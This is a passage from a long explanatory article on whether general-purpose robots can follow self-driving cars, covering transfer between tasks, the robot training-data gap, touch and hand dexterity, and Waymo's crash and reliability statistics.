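One experiment suggests why new tasks are getting easier. Ai and colleagues trained one version of the model without the most varied fifth of its robot data, and another without a random fifth. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the varied part did much worse on new short tasks. Learning many different tasks therefore seems to help with the next one, as the optimists' version of the effort model requires. The team says it can't be certain which tasks are really new, because the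 training data is so large that it may contain similar movements under another name. For example, the robot had never used an air fryer, but some of the human videos and outside datasets showed similar appliances.

In August 2026, Generalist claimed that a single demonstration could be enough to teach a robot a task. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model with a 30-second context window (a short working memory). Staff load a recording of the movement into this window, and the robot attempts the task straight away, without retraining. Skild AI, another robotics start-up, says its S1 model can learn tasks of up to ten minutes from one video. Nvidia, which supplied some of the technology behind S1, describes it in similar terms.

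| Model and date | What was new | Teaching for each task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, December 2025 | Holson's household tasks | Under 9 hours of data for most | 52% |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Short tasks, or known tasks on another robot | None | 60–80% |
| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | Ten simple tasks | One demonstration of 3–12 seconds | 59% |
| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | Ten simple tasks | Five minutes of data | 83% |

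The figures for GEN-1.5 come from eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*. The companies made every measurement in the table themselves and chose most of the tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* says the company's announcement included no independent validation. The rows also can't form a trend line, because making a sandwich is much harder than a movement of 12 seconds or less. But for short tasks, the results make the most pessimistic version of the effort model, in which each task takes as much effort as the first, very unlikely.

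There is less independent evidence, and it is less encouraging. *Zero-WAM*, a research paper from August 2026, says that performing tasks never seen in training "remains a central challenge". Anthropic tested whether general AI models could control robots themselves. When the models had to work out the arm's movements at a low level, newer ones were better at reaching and grasping, but they finished the whole task at most 5.5% of the time. They did better when they could send instructions to a ready-made robot model. This fits Gajewski's hope that existing AI can chain together short skills, although someone has to supply those skills first.

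Outside testers are starting to measure transfer more carefully. Epoch AI, a research institute, rates robots on how well they cope with new places and objects, as well as on reliability, speed and cost. It can only assess tasks with enough demonstrations or deployments, so its ratings still depend partly on what companies choose to show. *MESA* (2026) proposes a framework that distinguishes between generalising to, roughly, new combinations of skills (compositional), new meanings (semantic) and new arrangements of objects (spatial).

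### What Waymo needs in each new city

Waymo's expansion to new cities was a version of this test. Its driverless service took nearly five years to grow from one city to five, then only 15 months to reach about 15 cities. Much of the skill evidently transferred, although Waymo also had more money and more than twice as many cars by the end.

Adding a city still takes work, because Waymo has to validate its system in each one. This validation is like the day of installation and testing in the effort model, but it takes much longer than a day.

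Moving to a new city mostly changes a self-driving car's surroundings, since its task stays the same. Freeway driving is closer to a new task, and Waymo has had more trouble with it, as its two suspensions this year showed. A robot that can clean hotel rooms might spread from hotel to hotel as Waymo spreads from city to city. But we can infer little from Waymo's expansion about how hard it would be to teach that robot to cook.

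### Tasks that last for hours

Many tasks in real work take much longer than the demonstrations. Rebuilding a car engine or assembling kitchen cabinets takes a person hours. Holson described frying an egg and taking out the rubbish as "long horizon" tasks, but neither took him more than five minutes. One of the more ambitious demonstrations of early 2026, by Figure's Helix 02 model, lasted four minutes and included 61 actions, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

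At Figure's pace, a two-hour task would involve about 1,830 actions. If each action independently had a 99.9% chance of success, the robot would have about a 16% chance of completing them all without an error. A robot can often retry a failed action, so its chance of finishing would be higher, but it has to notice the error before it takes further steps that depend on that action.

A robot also has to remember what it has done. The part of π0.7 that controls the arms receives at most six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart. Physical Intelligence's software extends the robot's memory to about 15 minutes by turning older observations into written notes, Understanding AI reports. Robots need to compress what they observe because their sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day. Notes may be enough to record that a potato is in the air fryer, but they are less likely to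 record how tight each bolt in an engine felt.

Driving demands much less memory than a mechanic's work. On a three-hour journey, a car mainly needs to know where it is, where it's going and what has happened around it in the last few seconds. Self-driving companies never had to solve the memory problem in the form that a robot mechanic would face, which supports the sceptics' case.

Plenty of jobs avoid the problem, however. Physical Intelligence has published a video of its π0.6 model packing customers' orders for a full shift on robots made by Ultra, which says they worked autonomously 96.4% of the time. The shift lasts for hours, but the robot repeats one short task and needs no memory of a parcel once it is packed. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, thinks robot companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and leave longer planning to the developers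 of general AI models. This plan is sensible for warehouses but risky for work like a mechanic's, where a rusted bolt may turn up halfway through a job. Anthropic also found that the general models still fail when a robot needs a stable memory of where things are.

### A test that would settle the question

An outside laboratory could draw 100 tasks at random from real jobs such as hotel cleaning, car repair and care work, including some tasks that last for hours. It would give them to a robot company in random order, so that the easy ones didn't all come first, and test the robot in buildings the company had never seen. For each task, it would count all the hours people spent on demonstrations, coaching, installation, checks and any other work the company needed before the robot met the standard expected of a new employee.

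Some tasks are harder than others, so the laboratory would compare the average hours per task for the last 20 tasks with the average for the first 20. If the two were about equal, the sceptics would be right that variety multiplies the difficulty. If each task took 1% fewer hours than the one before, the last 20 would need about 45% as many hours as the first 20. If each took 3% fewer, they would need about 9%, and at that rate even 1,000 tasks would take only about 33 times as many hours as the first task.

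## Training data, hands and touch

A robot learns a new task faster if it has already practised many others, but robots have far less recorded practice to learn from than self-driving cars. Most robots also have simple grippers instead of hands, and almost no sense of touch. If data is the main shortage, companies can probably fix it with money and large fleets of robots, but more video may do little for any jobs that also need better hands and a sense of touch.

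### Why cars collect data and robots don't

A car with cameras can record the road along with how far the driver turned the wheel and pressed the pedals. Driving software has to produce the same commands, so an ordinary commute provides a training example at almost no extra cost. Scrubbing a frying pan leaves no such record. There usually isn't a camera, and a camera wouldn't show how hard each finger was pressing. A person's hand also has a different shape from a robot's, so the robot can't simply copy its movements.

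Tesla's customers had driven 18.0 billion miles with the company's supervised driving software by late November 2026, 7.17 billion of them in cities, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. They added the last billion in little more than three weeks. In all of 2021 they drove only about 6 million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles*. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that this total covers only city streets.

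Robot companies measure training data in hours rather than miles. Tesla's 18 billion miles would have taken 600 million hours at an average of 30 mph. Waymo's city taxis are slower, and at an average of 20 mph their miles would have taken about 14 million hours.

Robot datasets are tiny by comparison. Generalist AI, the start-up behind GEN-1.5, trained its earlier GEN-1 model on half a million hours of real-world data. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, gathered more than 100,000 hours of robotics data within a year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Video of people is easier to collect. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that the developers of the robot model Dyna-2 used a million hours of it.

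| Collection | What it records | Hours | Equivalent in years, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, to November 2026 | Software driving while a person watches | 600 million | 68,000 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Driverless cars on city streets | 14 million | 1,500 |
| Dyna-2 | Video of people | 1 million | 114 |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | Real-world handling of objects | 500,000 | 57 |
| Scale AI | Robotics data | Over 100,000 | 11 |

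GEN-1's whole dataset is half a million hours long. At their recent pace, Tesla's customers together drive that long in about eight hours. But this comparison exaggerates Tesla's advantage, because the company's counter measures distance, not stored video, and the software learns very little from an hour on an empty motorway.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the shortage in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that developers use to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of robot motion, which many people and robots had produced in less than a year. At that rate, he wrote,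 a general-purpose robot with as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

To get this figure, he converts data into reading time. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Goldberg cites a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the conversion and doesn't show the arithmetic, but it can be roughly reconstructed. If a model learns from 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need roughly 85,000 years to read them all. A reader twice as fast would need half as long. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg gives the same 100,000 years for text alone, so the figure is only a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

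Nobody knows how many hours of robot motion are worth an hour of reading. An hour of reading at this speed covers 15,000 words. If a robot records the positions of 30 joints 50 times a second, an hour of motion contains 5.4 million numbers, plus the video, but nearly all of those numbers are almost identical to the ones just before them. Variety also matters, because a robot would learn much less from a year of folding one kind of towel than from a year spread over a thousand jobs.

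Robots may not need 100,000 years of data, which is how much one kind of model happened to use. Robot foundation models are usually built on vision-language models, so they already benefit from the text those models were trained on. People can cook and tie shoelaces by the age of 20, although evolution gave them a large head start.

The gap is also closing faster than Goldberg's calculation implies. Eight months after his editorial, GEN-1's dataset held about 57 years of data, though Generalist may have collected it differently from the dataset he had in mind. If the largest dataset doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years in about 2037. That growth rate is only an illustration, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the rate. Goldberg thinks large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and mainly disputes how soon.

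### Paying people to demonstrate

Teleoperation is the most direct way to get robot data, because it records the robot's own movements, but it is slow. Goldberg told The Robot Report that every eight hours of work gives just eight more hours of data. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, has built a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people steer robots through rooms that include a mock convenience store, according to the Hindustan Times.

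Money could solve much of this. Goldberg's 100,000 years are about 877 million hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, recording them would cost about $17.5 billion, excluding robots, and would take 440,000 people a working year. A group of very rich companies could fund that if they were confident it would work.

But more hours won't improve the quality of the examples. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Holson points out that operators usually can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists or anything at its fingertips, and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. He guesses from videos that the robots are precise to within 1 to 3 cm. That is precise enough to fold towels, but not to demonstrate how to thread a needle.

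### Watching people at work

Video provides training data without the need for a robot. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, including a lot of cooking and folding, but says software can't reliably recover exact finger movements in three dimensions from flat footage. He doesn't expect this to change in the foreseeable future.

Companies have partly avoided the problem by filming from the worker's viewpoint. Some of Tesla's staff wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do simple chores. Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, pays people to wear sensors at their jobs and sometimes covers their whole salary. It also runs a cleaning company that cleans a home free for three hours in exchange for the recordings. Later visits start at $10 an hour because more footage of the same kitchen is worth less to the company.

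First-person video seems surprisingly useful. In the HumanScale study, which *Open-HumanWAM* summarises, training on video of people sometimes produced better results than training on the same number of hours of robot data. This may be because people work faster than robots and do more varied things in an hour. *Open-HumanWAM* itself finds that variety helps as well as volume, and that robots need fewer examples of their own after learning from people. But *EgoStudy* (2026) warns that differences between human and robot movement can limit how much carries over, even when software tracks the person's hands accurately. Developers therefore still finish the training on a robot. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), Generalist claims that GEN-1 needs about an hour of robot data for each new task.

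### How much each extra hour helps

Researchers have started to publish scaling laws for this kind of data, which are formulas that relate the amount of training to the size of a model's errors. In *EgoScale* (2026), researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video, then measured how badly each one predicted people's hand movements in 2,000 clips it hadn't seen. The results fit this formula almost perfectly:

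error = a − b × log(D)

Here D is the number of hours, and a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the results. Every doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount, so each further improvement of the same size takes more data than the last. The researchers increased the data 20-fold, from 1,000 hours to 20,000. To reduce the error by the same amount again, they would need 400,000 hours, and after that 8 million. The formula must eventually fail, because an error can't fall below zero.

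A smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee a more reliable robot, because the model can get slightly better at every movement and the robot can still drop a glass. *EgoScale* also reports that performance on real robots improved as the data grew. That result makes the formula more convincing, but it gives no basis for predicting when a robot would be as reliable as a customer needs.

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a similar law for robot tasks such as handling clothes. The company then had 270,000 hours of data and announced that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". It went on to nearly double its dataset for GEN-1. Generalist reports that GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for the previous model, but says that the new model "does not solve all tasks" and that it expects more physical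 experience to help. Since Generalist still benefits so much from more data, it is evidently still short of it, even if it knows how to get more.

### Simulated dancing and simulated cooking

A computer can simulate years of practice in hours, and many robots learned to run, dance and do backflips this way. During these movements, a robot mostly touches only the floor. Its maker knows the weight of its limbs and the strength of its motors, so the simulation can be fairly accurate. Developers can also vary the floor's slipperiness and height at random until the robot finds a way of moving that works on all the simulated floors.

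Handling objects is much harder to simulate. Goldberg explains that handling depends on tiny changes in the shape of materials and on friction from microscopic bumps, which engineers can hardly measure. The resulting errors in the simulation are small, but they matter as soon as the robot touches a real object. Random variation helps less here, because the right movement depends on the object. A grip firm enough for a wet bottle would crush a paper cup. BLOG@CACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* notes that robots that have learned to handle objects in simulation can do worse with real ones.

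A robot that dances well may still not notice much around it. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, the Hindustan Times reports. The robot performs a practised routine beautifully until it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child. Developers can add obstacles such as kerbs to the simulation, but only the ones they think of.

Driving is better suited to simulation than cooking, because a car has to avoid other road users rather than handle them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes checking millions of real miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. The company found that replaying recorded traffic was not enough, because the other cars did not react when the robotaxi departed from the recording. In its newer simulations they do react. If the robotaxi brakes, the simulated driver behind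 it brakes too, so the software can practise dangerous situations that rarely occur on real roads. Waymo can also compare these reactions with its recordings of real drivers, whereas a robot company has much less real data to compare with a simulation of cooking.

World models might narrow this difference. They generate interactive video of a scene, and they learn from recordings how the scene should change, instead of relying on equations that engineers write. Waymo and Wayve already use them to train cars. Robotics researchers are using similar methods, and some new models learn to predict both what a robot's camera will show next and how the robot should move. But world models do poorly in situations unlike their training data, according to the Hindustan Times, so people still have to record the unusual cases. A generated video can also look right when the forces it implies are wrong.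 For example, a jar lid that turns easily looks much the same as one that needs a strong twist until the hand slips.

Developers can combine all these kinds of data. Nvidia describes the training data for its GR00T N1 robot model as a pyramid, with plentiful web data and human video at the bottom, simulated data in the middle, and a small amount of real robot data at the top.

### Data from robots that already have jobs

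Goldberg prefers to put useful robots to work and collect data from them as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, makes machines that sort parcels. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and together recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per parcel. They drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps. Ambi then used its data and experience to develop a machine that stacks parcels, a very different job.

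This is the closest robots have come to collecting data the way cars do, and a larger fleet could collect it very quickly. The head of a Californian robotics company told the Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could gather data much faster than YouTube gains new video. Goldberg's figure for YouTube makes this plausible. Working around the clock, the robots would record 10,000 years of data a year and match YouTube's 35,000 in three and a half years. With eight-hour shifts, they would need more than a decade.

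But 10,000 robots moving the same plastic crate would mostly record the same few seconds again and again. Customers buy robots for repetitive work because robots are best at it, and repetitive work produces the least varied data. To get general-purpose robots from this method, companies will probably have to accept less profitable jobs or pay for some of the varied data themselves.

### Brooks's argument about touch

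In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks doubts that companies can solve the problem by collecting more video. They plan to repeat what worked for speech, images and language, where researchers trained large networks on huge datasets. Brooks argues that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a well-chosen form. Speech software cuts sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and separates the high and low frequencies, using methods from the telephone industry. Image software arranges the camera's numbers into a grid, then processes them with a network modelled partly on the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models split English into about 50,000 kinds of token and represent each one as a long list of numbers.

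These methods were available because people had long known how to record speech, pictures and writing for others to hear, see or read later. Nobody has an equivalent way to record and replay touch.

He also argues that people rely heavily on touch. He describes an experiment in the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish scientist who has studied touch for decades. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she dropped a match, failed to pick it up from the table, fumbled with another and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect steady pressure, and others detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force, so a person can feel how heavy a pan is.

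Video does not record touch or force, so Brooks thinks companies such as Figure and Tesla, which have bet on video of people, are collecting the wrong data. He suspects that their robots are also learning the wrong thing, because current methods usually turn the latest sensor readings into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

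His history supports a milder conclusion. Three successes with carefully prepared inputs don't prove that the preparation is always necessary, and many newer image models have dropped much of the brain-like structure he describes. Video also contains some indirect evidence of force. *EgoStudy* points out that video shows the effects of an action, such as an object moving as a hand grasps it. A model could learn from a flattened sponge that someone pressed it hard, but it would learn much less from video of a bolt, which looks the same whether it is finger-tight or about to snap.

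The match experiment is evidence for both sides. It shows that fingertip touch makes people much faster and more reliable, but the woman eventually lit the match using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. Physical Intelligence's robots were similarly slow at Holson's household tasks. But the woman had spent her whole life learning with working fingertips, which no robot has done.

### Tasks that seemed to need touch

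Brooks used two of Holson's tasks to illustrate how much dexterity a humanoid would need: cleaning peanut butter off its own hand, and hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. A few months later, Physical Intelligence's robots cleaned off the peanut butter using grippers that only open and close. Cameras and good training can evidently replace touch in more tasks than many roboticists expected. But the robots were unreliable, and none hung up the shirt.

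Makers of robot hands are adding touch sensing to their newest products, which suggests they don't think cameras are enough for every task. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* reports that the Wave, a hand from the Singaporean company Sharpa, has about 1,000 touch-sensing points in each fingertip, and that the next hand from its rival BrainCo will also sense touch. The main difficulty is making the sensors last. Some companies have fitted thousands into one fingertip, but Newman says none has made sensors that small durable enough for heavy use.

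Adding touch also creates a new shortage of data. A million hours of ordinary video contains no touch readings, so a company with touch-sensitive hands has to start collecting again. Researchers at MIT have tried one solution, which Brooks considers promising. A person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 cm away. When they move their fingers, the robot hand copies them and handles an object, and its sensors record the touch that goes with each movement. The wearer feels some of the force through the joints. This works, but each hour of data requires an hour of somebody's time.

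### How good robot hands are

Brooks wrote in 2025 that no human-like robot hand had shown much dexterity "in any general sense", judging the hands by what they can do in practice. The Hindustan Times wrote in December 2026 that the best robot hands "match, or surpass, the dexterity of a human hand", which fits their specifications. The hands improved between the two statements, but the statements differ mostly because they are about different things.

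| Measure | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Independent movements | About 21 to 24 | 22 in the Sharpa Wave, up to 27 in others, 6 in many cheaper hands |
| Touch sensors per fingertip | About 1,000 | About 1,000 in the Sharpa Wave |
| Fine detail | Can tell two points apart at about 3 mm | 0.03 to 0.1 mm in the best camera-based fingertips |
| Sensitivity to force | Notices a change of about 0.16 newtons in a force of 1 newton | Typical error of about 0.026 newtons in good conditions |
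| Pinch strength | About 70 newtons | A few dozen newtons per fingertip in research hands |
| Working life | Decades, because skin and muscle heal | Fragile; tiny sensors wear out under heavy use |

A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple. Most of the figures for detail, force and strength come from BLOG@CACM, which concludes that individual parts can already outperform human fingertips but complete robot hands are far from matching them. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* puts the human fingertip at about 2,500 receptors per square centimetre, well above Brooks's count, which includes only one broad class of receptor. The two-point test also makes human touch look cruder than it is. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, and Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told the Hindustan Times that robot hands still can't match human sensitivity.

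Robot hands are difficult to make both stronger and longer-lasting because they have little room inside. A motor strong enough to grip a heavy tool is too big to fit in a finger. Designers can use a small motor with high gearing, but this makes the robot finger stiff, and it can break from a knock that would push a human finger aside. They can instead put the motors outside the fingers and pull the joints with cords, like tendons. Extra motors also add weight, so the arm has to be stronger.

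Price and durability are also obstacles. A Sharpa Wave often costs more than $50,000, so a pair can cost more than the rest of the robot. An open-source hand called CRAFT costs about $600 and can pick up a raspberry without squashing it, but doing that once is much easier than working for years in a factory. The founders of Kyber Labs, a start-up that makes robot hands, told the technology writer John Koetsier that the best hands "break all the time" and that none was doing routine work, though they have an interest in criticising competitors. Brooks, who sold factory robots with grippers, similarly says that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* more optimistically predicts good hands for a few thousand dollars within five years.

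Many jobs don't need a human-like hand. A simple gripper is enough for crates and parcels. Boston Dynamics gave its Atlas humanoid three-fingered hands, with one finger working as a thumb. Its director of robot behaviour told Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* that Atlas can grasp "almost anything that we throw at it". Better hands matter more for using tools made for people, handling long, thin objects, and turning something over between the fingers, which electricians and mechanics do all day.

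### Would more data be enough?

Tesla has run something close to an experiment on this question. Musk said that safe unsupervised driving at scale might need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla's customers passed that mark during 2026 and have since driven 8 billion more, but even the newest version of the software requires them to watch the road at all times, as *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the company's robotaxis have driven about 10 million autonomous miles, but that Tesla hasn't made clear whether this includes supervised driving.

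Waymo removed the driver with a small fraction of Tesla's mileage. It uses lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, and a separate safety system can reject a path that breaks traffic laws or risks a collision. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Tesla's software works on far more roads, but it suggests that better sensors and careful engineering can replace an enormous amount of data. Goldberg recommends the same approach for robots. Roboticists disagree about this. In a debate that accompanied Goldberg's editorial, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT made the case for learning from data, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

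A robot company could first test whether its hardware is good enough by having skilled operators control the robot to do a job such as rewiring a socket, with only its cameras to guide them. If they could do it reliably, the robot's hands and sensors would be adequate, and it might need only better training. If they still failed after months of practice, the company should suspect the hands, the lack of touch or the controls before paying for more recordings of the same kind.

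It could then train the same robot on 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of varied work, once with cameras alone and once with touch as well. It would test the robot on unfamiliar objects and on jobs where force matters but is hard to see, such as tightening bolts or finding a loose wire behind a panel. If the robot with only cameras kept improving until it was as reliable as a trained worker, Brooks would be wrong and camera data alone would be enough. If it stopped improving well short of that while the robot with touch kept improving, he would be right that the videos lack touch information the robot needs.

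## Reliability and the cost of mistakes

Levine and Hausman argued that robots can start work early because most of their mistakes do little harm. If they are right, driving could be harder in one important way, even though it takes fewer skills. A car has to be far more reliable than a robot before anyone will let it drive unsupervised, and its maker has to prove that reliability.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

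Human drivers set a higher standard than their reputation suggests. About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a press release from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. That is one death every 91 million miles. Estimates for parts of 2026 are similar. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first three months. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, a non-profit that makes its own estimates, gives 1.12 for the first six.

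Suppose a company wants to show that its cars cause no more than 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is roughly e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if the fleet has driven n miles without a death, the company can be 95% confident that the death rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring 3/n down to the target rate, the fleet must drive about 273 million miles without a death.

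Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the think tank RAND. Using the death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles, which would have taken a fleet of 100 test cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it was below the human rate, would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, because the estimate only becomes that precise after almost 100 deaths. They concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars were safe by test-driving alone.

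A large enough fleet can drive the 273 million miles that the rule of three requires. Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, a rate that covers that distance in about 16 months, and they had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026.

But there were deaths during those miles. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. With one death, the requirement rises from 273 million miles to about 430 million, and with two it rises to about 570 million. Clubic notes that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Even at Waymo's present pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take 42 years.

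The calculation also assumes that the miles are comparable. The national death rate includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's total covers only city streets. Waymo's software has changed many times since its first driverless miles, and a rare but deadly fault introduced by an update would not show up in the miles that older versions drove.

### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure them with far fewer miles. The newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives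 most. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

Waymo has since applied the same method to all 271 million miles, though this update hasn't been through peer review separately. Waymo reports these rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
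| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. An earlier paper found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, and that figure barely changed as the mileage grew 38-fold.

The human crash rates are partly guesswork, because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its figures don't account for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. They also don't show how the cars perform in snow, because the cities in the comparison get hardly any.

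Crash rates are also easy to compare wrongly, because a crash can be counted once or once for each vehicle involved. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. American drivers together have one police-reported crash about every 540,000 miles, but since most crashes involve more than one vehicle, each driver is in one about every 300,000 miles. A robotaxi company has to compare its cars with the second number, or they will look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

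The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government, which include trivial incidents such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 real crashes to the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. They had 81% fewer injury crashes.

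The results varied by city: Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes in San Francisco is 90% fewer. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because a car may be much better at avoiding serious crashes than minor ones. In Waymo's data, nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are between two vehicles travelling one behind the other, including those where the Waymo car is hit from behind.

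Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its rivals. IIHS president David Harkey called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but said the current data couldn't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)).

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics also object to the average for human drivers because it includes old cars and distracted people, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change current safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That answer is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a careful driver deciding whether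 to ride in one could still want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that overall figures can work as publicity that plays down edge cases and embarrassing traffic jams.

Even with these reservations, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do on city streets. But the public may not accept driverless cars that are only as safe as a human driver, or even several times safer, and no laundry robot will have to meet a standard like that. Jonathan Adkins, who runs GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars "to be flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Cruise lost its business after one terrible crash that a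 human driver had started.

### A job with 100 steps

A robot doesn't need to be as reliable as a self-driving car, but it can succeed at almost every movement and still fail most of its jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot finishes 0.99^100 of its jobs, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step it finishes 90%, and at 99.99% it finishes 99%.

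These figures assume that the robot never fixes a mistake. A person who drops a sock just picks it up. If p is the chance that a step succeeds and c is the share of failures that the robot notices and repairs in time, then the chance of finishing N steps is

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ᴺ

| Success per step | No failures repaired | Half repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% | 99% |
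| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

A robot that repairs 90% of its failures finishes as many jobs as one that fails a tenth as often and repairs nothing. This helps robot companies, because teaching a robot to pick up a dropped sock is probably much easier than teaching it never to drop one. Drivers can repair mistakes too, for instance by steering back into their lane, but they may have only a second to do it.

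Repair has limits because some failures are permanent. If one failure in ten breaks something, c can't go above 90%, and a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps can't finish more than about 90% of its jobs, however good it is at recovering. False alarms also take time. A robot that wrongly detects a failure at 5% of steps will stop to check about five times per job. This matters little when folding towels, but it could be a serious problem on a moving production line.

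### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team for about five years, described improving reliability as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Patel. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. His rule of thumb was that each further nine takes about the same amount of work as the last, even though it removes fewer failures. He recalled that a Waymo ride he took around Palo Alto in about 2014 was basically perfect, and that he thought at the time the technology was very close. He estimated that the Tesla team got through two or three nines during his years there.

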